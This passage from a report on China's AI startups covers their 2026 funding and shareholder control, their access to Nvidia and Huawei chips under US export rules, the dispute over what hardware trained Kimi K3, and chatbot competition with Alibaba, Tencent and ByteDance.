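| China Telecom | – | 3 | 0.5% | 0 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after the new money. Investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for new shares that make up 17.43% of the company, which implies a valuation of 605 billion. Adding the new money to the pre-money valuation of 500 billion reported in August gives the same result, which is within 2% of Yicai Global's figure.

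Priority in later rounds proved valuable. Monolith, IDG and two other first-round funds had priority to buy shares in the second round. By then, the stake Tencent had bought with its first 10 billion yuan was worth about 14 billion on paper.

### Whether Alibaba and ByteDance took part

杨 lists all 31 outside partners in the second round, and neither company is among them or among the first-round partners. Alibaba had at least considered investing. The Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES reported in April that Alibaba and Tencent were both in talks with DeepSeek.

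Alibaba or ByteDance could still have a small indirect stake in DeepSeek through an investment fund. Monolith's fund alone took money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the bubble tea chain Mixue, and some industrial investors had to invest through funds like it. But DeepSeek vetted the funds' backers, so it would have known if either company was among them.

Neither company has explained its absence. ByteDance has generally built its own models instead of buying stakes in other developers. Alibaba's absence is harder to explain, since it has invested in almost all the other startups. It may have disliked the terms, or DeepSeek may not have wanted a shareholder whose Qwen models compete with its own for developers who download open weights. But Tencent also develops models, so competition alone didn't rule out an investor.

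### MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, controls his company by a more common method, weighted voting rights, which give a founder's shares extra votes. The W in the company's Hong Kong stock name, which ends in "WP", marks this arrangement. Hong Kong allows up to ten votes per share. If a hypothetical founder owned 20% of a company and had ten votes per share, while everyone else had one, the founder would cast 71% of the votes (2.0 ÷ 2.8). An investor with 13.66% of the shares, which was Alibaba's stake in MiniMax before the listing, would cast less than 5%. On a few matters, such as changes to the company's constitution, every share has one vote.

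Only Yan and his holding companies count as MiniMax's controlling shareholders, a term that in Hong Kong covers anyone with at least 30% of the votes or the power to choose most of the board. Alibaba, the largest of the internet companies among MiniMax's shareholders, doesn't qualify.

Zhipu has no weighted voting rights, so to keep control its founders have to hold enough shares themselves or win other shareholders' support. In principle this leaves Zhipu more open to pressure from investors than MiniMax or DeepSeek. But its outside shares are spread among many investors, who would have to act together.

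Listing also ended any special rights the investors held. Hong Kong's exchange generally requires early investors' vetoes and rights to appoint directors to end when a company's shares start trading. Since January 2026, Alibaba and Tencent have therefore mostly had the same rights as anyone else who buys Zhipu or MiniMax shares. A director whom an investor nominated before the listing can stay on but has to win re-election like the others.

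Moonshot is the hardest of the four to assess because it hasn't published a prospectus. Alibaba holds preferred stock there, probably a fifth of the company or more. Preferred shareholders in private startups usually get contractual vetoes and often a board seat. Alibaba's large stake would have put it in a good position to ask for both, but there is no public record of whether it did. Tencent's investment in August 2024 doesn't settle the question, because Alibaba may have had a veto and chosen not to use it. Moonshot still competes with Alibaba, so Alibaba doesn't appear to direct the business day to day, whatever rights it has.

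### What state shareholders get

State investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second round, up from 2% of the first, 智东西 reports. Their stakes from both rounds total about 4.9% of the company, but only the national AI fund's 0.39% carries votes. China Mobile and China Telecom, the state-owned phone operators, invested through the partnership and have no more say than Tencent. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

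The national fund has better rights than the limited partners because it is a registered shareholder. Under Chinese company law, it can read the minutes of shareholder meetings and the resolutions of the board, ask to inspect the company's account books, and buy its proportional share of most new issues. The limited partners can demand to see only the partnership's books, unless DeepSeek agrees to give them more information. But with 0.39% of the votes, the fund can't block a resolution or call a special shareholders' meeting, which takes 10%.

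A contract can give a small state stake more power. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. It is unclear whether the national fund has a similar right at DeepSeek. DoNews reports that the other outside investors got no board seats but doesn't make clear whether the fund did.

City funds have backed Zhipu and other startups. Local governments have long used such investments to attract companies, though in January 2025 China's cabinet told them not to set up investment funds for this purpose. They often ask for a local office, jobs or further spending in the area. Zhipu's city backers may have set such conditions, but these would affect where the company expands more than what it builds.

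The phone operators may have invested to win business. They sell cloud services to companies and government offices, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, points to those customers as a possible link with DeepSeek. This motive is a guess, and no report describes a commercial commitment that came with their shares.

Owning shares adds little to the power the Chinese state already has over these companies. Regulators can refuse to approve a model, and they stopped Ant's share sale in 2020 without a shareholder's vote. If officials wanted DeepSeek to delay a release, they would be unlikely to rely on China Mobile's 1.3% stake.

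### Influence without votes

Shareholders without votes can still influence a startup if it needs something else from them. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board during the November 2023 crisis but had a great deal of influence over the outcome. China's internet companies offer startups customers and computing power, and some of the platforms that joined DeepSeek's second round plan to do business with it, 杨 reports.

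DeepSeek is well placed to resist this sort of pressure. It has just raised enough money to buy a lot of its own computing power, and the first-round investors can't easily threaten to sell. Tencent could stop offering DeepSeek's models in its apps, but it was using them before it owned any shares, presumably because its users wanted them. A startup that rents its servers from a shareholder is more exposed, even if its founder holds most of the votes.

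## Where the startups get their computing power

AI model startups spend most of the money they raise on computing. Most of them rent it, often from an internet company that owns some of their shares. When that company buys new shares, the startup uses the cash to rent chips from it, and the cash comes back as revenue for the company's cloud division. Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud, according to a July 2026 Bloomberg report cited by Rooprai of Reuters.

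### What the startups spend

Zhipu paid about 1.55 billion yuan for computing used in research in 2024, according to its listing prospectus. That was five times its revenue and roughly 70% of its research and development spending. In the first half of 2025 the share was about 72%. If it stayed there all year, some 2.3 billion of the 3.18 billion yuan that Zhipu spent on research in 2025 went on computing. MiniMax spent $189 million on research and development in 2024, mostly on cloud computing for training, and had revenue of $30.5 million, according to its own prospectus. Neither company's research figure includes the cost of running finished models for users, so their total computing bills were higher.

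A startup could buy its own chips, but it would also need a building, a large power supply and engineers to run the machines, and the chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out. Chips are also hard to get in China. The internet companies bought Nvidia chips in bulk while that was legal, and some later got American approval to buy more. Zhipu can't easily do the same, because the US government put it on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025.

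It is harder to find out which suppliers get the money. Hong Kong's listing rules make a company disclose its larger dealings with any shareholder that holds at least 10%. The rule covered MiniMax's dealings with Alibaba but not with Tencent, which held 2.6%. Moonshot is unlisted and discloses almost nothing, so what the public knows about its suppliers comes from leaks.

### Paying for shares with computing time

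An investor can pay for its shares in cloud credits, which are prepaid computing time, instead of giving a startup cash to spend on the investor's cloud. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Alibaba had paid for part of its stakes in startups this way. Alibaba's annual report puts its total investment in Moonshot at about $0.8 billion but doesn't divide it into cash and credits.

The table uses invented terms close to those of the Moonshot deal. An investor puts $800 million into a startup at a post-money valuation of $2.5 billion, either all in cash or half in credits. The investor's cloud division spends 70 cents to supply each dollar's worth of computing.

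| | All cash | Half credits |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to the startup | $800 million | $400 million |
| Computing time to the startup | – | $400 million |
| Investor's stake | 32% | 32% |
| Investor's real cost | $800 million | $680 million |
| Headline valuation | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Valuation implied by the real cost | $2.5 billion | $2.1 billion |

The headline valuation counts the credits at full price, which makes it about $0.4 billion higher than if they were counted at their real cost to the investor. The credits may also be worth less than full price to the startup, because it can spend them with only one supplier and can't pay salaries with them.

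An all-cash deal can have the same result. If the startup takes $800 million in cash and then spends $400 million of it on the investor's cloud, the investor has again paid a net $680 million, including the cost of running the machines. But with cash, the startup could have bought its computing power elsewhere.

Credits cost a cloud company little when it has idle machines, but nearly their full price when it could have sold the same hours to someone else. Chinese clouds have been much closer to sold out than idle in 2026, so a credit deal signed now would cost Alibaba more than one signed in early 2024. It would also be worth more to the startup, which might not find the chips anywhere else.

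### What the loop adds to revenue and valuations

Under the American accounting rules that Alibaba follows, a company paid in shares for a service records revenue as it delivers the service. The cloud division's sales therefore grow even though no outside customer has paid cash. If the startup later raises money at a higher valuation, the investor can also record a gain on its shares. A guaranteed supply of chips makes the startup's plans more believable to the next investor.

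Alibaba's cloud business is too large for the loop to make it look much healthier than it is. The division had revenue of about $14.7 billion in the year to March 2024. If Moonshot had spent the whole $0.8 billion with Alibaba over two years, that would have added less than 3% a year to the division's revenue. The division's AI revenue comes mainly from Alibaba's own models, much of it from developers who pay to use Qwen, according to KrASIA. Renting machines to startups brings in less.

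The loop matters much more to the startup. If Moonshot rented 20,000 Nvidia chips at $2 an hour each, roughly what American providers charged for that generation in 2025, its annual bill would be $350 million. That is more than Moonshot's annualized revenue in June 2026 and about a sixth of the $2 billion it raised in May. A supplier that accounts for so much of a startup's costs could hurt it by raising the price or by serving its own model team first when machines run short. There is no evidence that Alibaba has done either to Moonshot.

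### Which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy

The United States has required licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions for Chinese customers. It could legally sell them the H800 until October 2023 and its successor, the H20, until April 2025. The US government allowed H20 sales again that summer, but China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. By the end of 2025, sales had almost stopped.

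The H200 is a full-strength chip from the same Hopper generation as the H20, and on paper it does about 6.7 times as many calculations per second. The United States began considering H200 applications case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

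By then China's government was the main obstacle, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

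The reported numbers don't fit together well. Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The article also cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter. Nvidia was reportedly asking Chinese buyers about $27,000 a chip, so $2.4 billion would pay for around 90,000. That fits the article's report that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. At the same price, 600,000 chips would have cost over $16 billion. Either many of those chips came through other channels, or Nvidia hasn't yet counted them as sales, or the estimate is much too high.

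Prices suggest that any H200 chips in Hong Kong haven't relieved the shortage. In October a Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) for each of two H200 cards, and a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times the price a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper and includes the B200, B300 and GB300. The United States bans its sale to Chinese companies without a licence, and officials restated the ban in May 2026, but smugglers still bring some in. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

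| Chip | American position | Chinese position | Supply in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Licence needed since April 2025 | Officials discouraged purchases in 2025 | Older stock, few new sales by late 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 | Case-by-case import permits | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Barred without a licence | – | Smuggled, or rented abroad |
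| Huawei Ascend | – | Government favours domestic chips | Limited by manufacturing |

### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Huawei is the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C joins two processors in one package and does about four fifths as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H200. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910C chips and does more calculations per second than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it uses about four times the power. China has plenty of electricity, so it can accept the higher power use more easily than most countries.

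The number of chips is a bigger constraint. American controls bar Huawei from the world's most advanced chip factories, and Chinese factories lack the best tools. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is also scarce. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Even if it did, their combined rated computing power would equal that of only about 480,000 H200s. The stockpile in Hong Kong, if the estimate is right, would add more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

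Chinese chips do better at running models than at training them. Training keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so a weak connection or a software fault can stop the entire job. A company answering users' questions can divide the work among small groups of chips and replace one that fails. Most researchers also write their programs for Nvidia's software. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, then went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Zhipu had more success with a smaller project, an image generator called GLM-Image, which it trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips and released in January 2026.

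Alibaba designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head and announced a more powerful one in September 2026, according to AP's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026). If T-Head can supply enough of these chips, Alibaba will depend less on Nvidia, but startups that rent its computing power will still depend on Alibaba.

### Chips rented abroad

American rules long focused on where a chip was, so a Chinese company could legally use Blackwells by renting them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Alibaba did this through its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which paid about $4.2 billion in advance to the Singapore company Megaspeed and others for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. That is about five times what Alibaba paid for its Moonshot shares.

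AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes internal Megaspeed records that Reuters obtained. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.) The records list a $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If each system is such a rack, the larger entry covers about 44,000 chips. The records don't identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. Alibaba may have wanted the capacity for Qwen, its cloud customers or both.

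This route narrowed sharply on 19 November 2026, when a new American rule took effect that regulates who uses a chip as well as where it is. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives "significant" computing power to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H200s, which score 15,832 each, or about 330 B200s, which score roughly 36,000 each. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing across them.

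A few hundred chips can run a small service or modest experiments, but they are too few to train a leading model. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, which should help ByteDance's video apps much more than model startups. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters.

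Four days later the US government put Apex, Megaspeed and five other entries on the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert equipment to unauthorised users. The government will normally refuse applications to supply them. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) notes that the listing is not a criminal conviction. Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed. Alibaba called the decision on Apex "erroneous", denied diverting any chips and promised to use "all legal avenues", according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

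### What trained Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week American officials were asking how the Chinese startup had trained it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had bought servers containing GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He said this broke American export rules, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of distilling an American model. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the government was investigating both allegations.

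Bloomberg published a different account about a week later. Its sources said Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba for about 20,000 of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, and that these supplied a key part of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Several people close to Moonshot said the chips were H200s. Alibaba told Reuters that "the alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us is completely groundless".

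Alibaba denied only the type of chip, not the 20,000-chip agreement, and wouldn't say which chips were involved, according to The Next Web. The Hopper generation also includes the H100, H800 and H20, so Alibaba's statement and most of Bloomberg's report can both be true. Chinese companies bought many H800s and H20s while that was legal, and Alibaba could have rented these to Moonshot without breaking any rule.

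The timing also makes it unlikely that K3 was trained on 20,000 newly licensed H200s in mainland China. Two days before K3's release, Kessler told Congress that hardly any had arrived, and China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August. If the chips were H200s, they were probably abroad or had entered China without a licence. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* suggests they were in Thailand. The Next Web says the location is unclear and notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented foreign-owned chips overseas and leased the capacity to customers in China.

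A cluster of this size could have trained a very large model. If 20,000 H200s ran for 90 days at 35% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is over twice Epoch AI's estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about a tenth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). H800s would be about as fast, but the slower connections between them would waste more time. With H20s, the total would fall to about 8 × 10²⁴. Whether Alibaba's cluster alone could have supplied the computing power for K3 therefore depends heavily on which chips it used.

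There is better evidence that Moonshot had access to Blackwell chips than that it trained its models on them. A person familiar with the company confirmed that it could get Blackwell computing through Southeast Asia but didn't say whether it rented or bought the chips. In July it was generally legal to rent them but not to buy them. Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot had "likely" trained its models on Blackwells. No published evidence links any particular set of chips to K3's training run, and Moonshot may well have used several sets.

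In November Bloomberg found financing documents for another deal, in which Moonshot appeared to rent 32 servers with a total of only 256 B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a liquor seller and borrowed 200 million yuan against them and the Moonshot contract. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked about the deal, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Even if the deal was real, these servers can't have trained K3, because the contract dates from August.

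### How much the cloud companies spend

Amazon planned to spend about four times as much in 2026 as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together spend in a year. The figures below are for capital spending, which is money spent on buildings and long-lived equipment. They cover different periods, and the American forecasts date from February 2026.

| Company | Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2026 forecast | about $200 billion |
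| Alphabet (Google) | 2026 forecast | $175–185 billion |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $88 billion |
| ByteDance | 2026 plan | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) |
| Alibaba | About 12 months to the end of 2025 | over $17 billion |
| Tencent | 2024 | 76.8 billion yuan ($10.7 billion) |

The Alibaba figure, from *Alibaba Anchors $350M MiniMax IPO as Cloud Intelligence Revenues Jump 34%*, covers only AI and cloud infrastructure and is consistent with the company's February 2025 promise to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. Amazon's total includes warehouses, so the gap in AI spending is a little smaller than it appears in the table. Payments for rented capacity abroad may not count as capital spending, in which case Alibaba's total spending on computing power would be higher than its figure.

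Chinese companies also get less for their money. The Qingyang contract came to about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was around four and a half times the going American rate. Smuggled chips are the extreme case, but buyers of legal chips compete for the same short supply.

Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get enough chips, not because they lack money. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that its spending for the year would fall short of its earlier guidance, and blamed the supply of chips. A Chinese cloud company with more cash than it can spend on servers may decide to invest some of it in startups, though none has given this as a reason.

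### Each country's share of computing power

In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's known AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, according to the research group Epoch AI. These figures are rough because Epoch's data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide large clusters of restricted chips. China's share has probably fallen since then, given how much more American companies have spent.

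The estimate also counts computers by location, so a Blackwell rack that Apex rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if engineers in Hangzhou use it every day. Chinese companies have therefore had access to more computing power than the 15% counted for China, and the November rule targets that difference. If Washington enforces the rule strictly, the computing power available to Chinese companies will fall closer to the amount inside China.

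### Whether scarcity makes the startups efficient

Some observers argue that the export controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek is the best example. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 chip to manage communication, a direct response to the American rules, which had left the H800 with slower connections to other chips than the H100.

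Moonshot's researchers reported in 2025 that Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, needed about half as much computation as the standard method. According to Bloomberg, Moonshot's K3 model beat Alibaba's own Qwen on important tests, although the two teams had similar training resources.

A shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese engineers towards particular ways of saving computing power without giving them a lasting advantage. Developers with plenty of chips also look for savings, because a more efficient method lets them train a better model on the same machines. Google researchers worked on mixtures of experts years before the export controls. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish most of their methods, so American companies can use them too, on far more chips.

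The developers mostly describe the shortage as a handicap. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its being trained with less computation than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Qwen, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could put far more into research. Researchers don't know in advance which ideas will work, and a company with few spare chips can try fewer of them. It also can't easily test whether an idea that works in a small model works in a large one.

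The shortage also affects customers. Zhipu limited new sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 because it lacked the machines to serve everyone. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens (pieces of words) of K3's output, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4, according to Fortune (2026), but still had to turn away new subscribers within days. Efficient training doesn't solve this problem, because serving each new user takes more computing power and a better model attracts more users.

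The companies' spending is probably the best evidence of how much the chip shortage affects them. Alibaba committed billions of dollars in advance for machines in Southeast Asia, and buyers in China pay several times the American price for Blackwells. They would have little reason to pay this much if clever engineering could replace the missing chips. By late July, Moonshot was already looking for more Blackwells to train its next model.

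## Competition for users and paying customers

Alibaba and Tencent both own part of Moonshot, but their own chatbots, Qwen and Yuanbao, compete with Moonshot's Kimi. Both companies still gain by competing hard. If Alibaba owns a fifth of Moonshot, each dollar of profit that Qwen takes from Moonshot earns Alibaba a dollar and reduces its share of Moonshot's profit by about 20 cents.

Chinese apps built around an AI model had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, up 85.4% from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026), which summarizes figures from the research firm QuestMobile. Most of these users pay nothing for the apps.

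### What an internet company starts with

Tencent and ByteDance can show an AI assistant to most of China at little cost because most people there already use their apps. In the first half of 2026, Tencent's WeChat had 1.15 billion monthly users and ByteDance's Douyin had 1.03 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). In March 2026, Tencent launched ClawBot, which appears as a contact in WeChat and passes users' requests to OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a computer, according to Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026).

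When ByteDance promotes its Doubao chatbot on its video app Douyin, it loses only what another advertiser would have paid for the space. A startup has to buy advertising to reach the same people, often from ByteDance or another internet company.

The cloud divisions also have sales teams and thousands of existing customers. A company that already rents storage from Alibaba can add a model to the same contract, while a startup must first find that customer and pass its security checks. By late 2025, ByteDance's Volcano Engine had more than 100 business customers that had each used over a trillion tokens, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025).

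An internet company can also lose money on AI for years. Gordon links Alibaba's heavy capital spending in 2025 to a 66% fall in its net income, but Alibaba still made a profit. A startup that spends more than it earns has to keep finding investors.

These advantages don't guarantee that people will use the product. Baidu's main app had 640 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, but people who had its Ernie chatbot used it fewer than 20 times that September.

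### The price war of 2024

In May 2024 Chinese developers cut the prices they charged other companies to use their models, some by more than 90%. DeepSeek, then little known, started the price cuts with V2, a cheap and capable model.

| May 2024 | Company | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek | 1 yuan for V2 |
| 11 | Zhipu | GLM-3 Turbo cut from 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| 15 | ByteDance | 0.8 yuan for Doubao Pro |
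| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 | Baidu | Two smaller Ernie models made free |
| 22 | Tencent | Smallest Hunyuan model made free |

DeepSeek could charge so little because V2 needed less computation per token. The internet companies had another reason to match its prices, since a customer who came for a free model might stay and pay for servers and databases. The startups had only their models to sell. Kai-Fu Lee said 01.AI wouldn't follow, calling the cuts a "lose-lose" strategy, and Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, also declined.

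At ByteDance's price, a customer that fed a trillion tokens into Doubao would have paid about 800,000 yuan ($110,000). Caixin Global valued the Chinese market for models sold through the cloud at only 1.29 billion yuan ($184 million) in the first half of 2025, even after it had grown more than fivefold in a year. Low prices like this help explain why the market was so small. ByteDance had the largest share, worth less than $70 million.

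Prices began to rise again in 2026 as demand outgrew the supply of chips. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu all raised theirs. When Zhipu reported its half-year results in August, its average price for model access had roughly doubled since the start of the year, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026).

### Doubao's rise and Kimi's fall

Moonshot's chatbot Kimi was the startups' biggest success with the public. It became popular in early 2024 because it could read very long documents, and on 18 March Moonshot raised the limit to 2 million Chinese characters. Four days later Alibaba, which had bought its large stake in Moonshot the month before, offered a limit of 10 million characters for free in its own chatbot.

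Moonshot advertised heavily that year to keep Kimi growing, but Kimi fell from third place among Chinese chatbots in August 2024 to seventh in June 2025, according to the tracking service AICPB. By Caixin Global's figures, Kimi's monthly users fell 73%, from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025.

ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023, and the app reached 172 million monthly users by late 2025. ByteDance could send people to it from Douyin, but Caixin Global also credits Doubao's handling of images and speech for its growth. ByteDance later connected Doubao to Douyin's shopping and local services. No startup could copy this because none owned such a business.

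### What DeepSeek R1 changed

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and made its chatbot free. It also published R1's weights under a licence that allows free commercial use.

DeepSeek's release of R1 hurt the startups. Their chatbots lost users to DeepSeek's app, which soon became the most popular in China with hardly any advertising. Their business customers could now get a strong model from almost any cloud company, because Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance all began hosting R1 within weeks. Moonshot had kept its best models closed and was charging for them while others offered similar models for free.

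Among the internet companies, Tencent benefited most from R1. Its Hunyuan models were weaker than the best Chinese models, and its chatbot app, Yuanbao, had few users. Tencent added R1 to Yuanbao on 13 February 2025 and within days was testing it in WeChat's search. It promoted Yuanbao widely, and on 3 March the app became the most downloaded free iPhone app in China.

Tencent then held shares in five of the six tigers, but it had little reason to pay any of them for a model when it could download R1 for free. The startups had hoped to become suppliers to their own investors, but this looked much less likely after January 2025.

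### The New Year giveaways of 2026

In February 2026 the internet companies paid people to try their chatbots. Doubao's Lunar New Year prizes included cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan, as well as 100,000 gadgets such as humanoid robots and electric cars, The Information reported. Qwen gave each user a 25-yuan shopping voucher, and Tencent offered 1 billion yuan in cash through Yuanbao. Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) for its campaign, nearly as much as Moonshot raised in its late-2025 funding round.

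Qwen's monthly users jumped from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 million and 190 million, according to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026). So Alibaba kept somewhat under half of the 250 million users it had gained. If it spent its full budget, it paid about 27 yuan ($4) for each user it kept. That's cheap for a company that also sells them groceries and plane tickets, but a startup with only a free chatbot would struggle to earn it back.

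Tencent's Yuanbao had fallen below 100 million monthly users by June, although Tencent owns the country's largest app. Doubao had about 500 million from March onwards and reached a record 528 million in June.

The table combines the latest counts. QuestMobile's monthly figures cover only apps, while 杜 and 罗's figures, from the data firm Xsignal, also include people who use a chatbot's website. The September figures for how often each person uses a chatbot are from 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

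| Chatbot | Owner | Monthly app users, first half of 2026 | Monthly app and web users, June 2026 | Uses per person, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 382 million | 528 million | 72.0 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 167 million | over 200 million | under 20 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 130 million | – | 65.9 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | – | under 100 million | 38.7 |
| Kimi | Moonshot | – | – | 26.2 |

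Qwen has more users than DeepSeek, but on average they use it less than a third as often. Many of the people Alibaba attracted with vouchers probably open the app only now and then. DeepSeek's users spent an average of 136.7 minutes on its app in September, slightly more than Doubao's users spent on theirs, and use was rising at DeepSeek while it was falling at Doubao. So a developer without an internet company's reach can win a large audience, though only DeepSeek has done it so far, and it earns very little from those users.

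### Coding, agents and customers abroad

The surviving startups mostly stopped pursuing the general public and looked for paying customers, whom they found mainly among programmers. A coding agent is a program that does a job, such as fixing a bug, in many steps, and it calls a model at each one. A single job can use far more tokens than a conversation, and companies will pay for those tokens because the agent saves their engineers time.

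MiniMax and Zhipu now earn most of their revenue from pay-as-you-go access and subscriptions for developers. The number of tokens Zhipu processed grew more than fortyfold between January and August 2026. 李 reports that daily use by Zhipu's ten largest customers grew nearly a hundredfold, which suggests that the company is coming to depend heavily on a few accounts.

Selling to developers also takes less advertising. MiniMax cut its sales and distribution costs by 17.9% in the first half of 2026 while its revenue nearly quadrupled, according to 财经网's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026), an article supplied by the company. Zhipu's selling costs fell by 14.8%.

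MiniMax has depended on foreign customers more than Zhipu has. It earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026). Foreign customers are more used to paying for software subscriptions, and Doubao and Yuanbao have little presence abroad. The foreign share fell from 71.8% a year earlier because sales in mainland China grew faster. Operating abroad also carries risks. In November 2026 Talkie, MiniMax's app for chatting with invented characters, became unavailable in Britain and Australia after reports that it had sent sexual comments to children.

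StepFun chose phone makers as customers and supplies models to Honor, OPPO and ZTE. It faces competition from an internet company there too. In December 2025, ByteDance and ZTE launched a phone with ByteDance's assistant built into the operating system.

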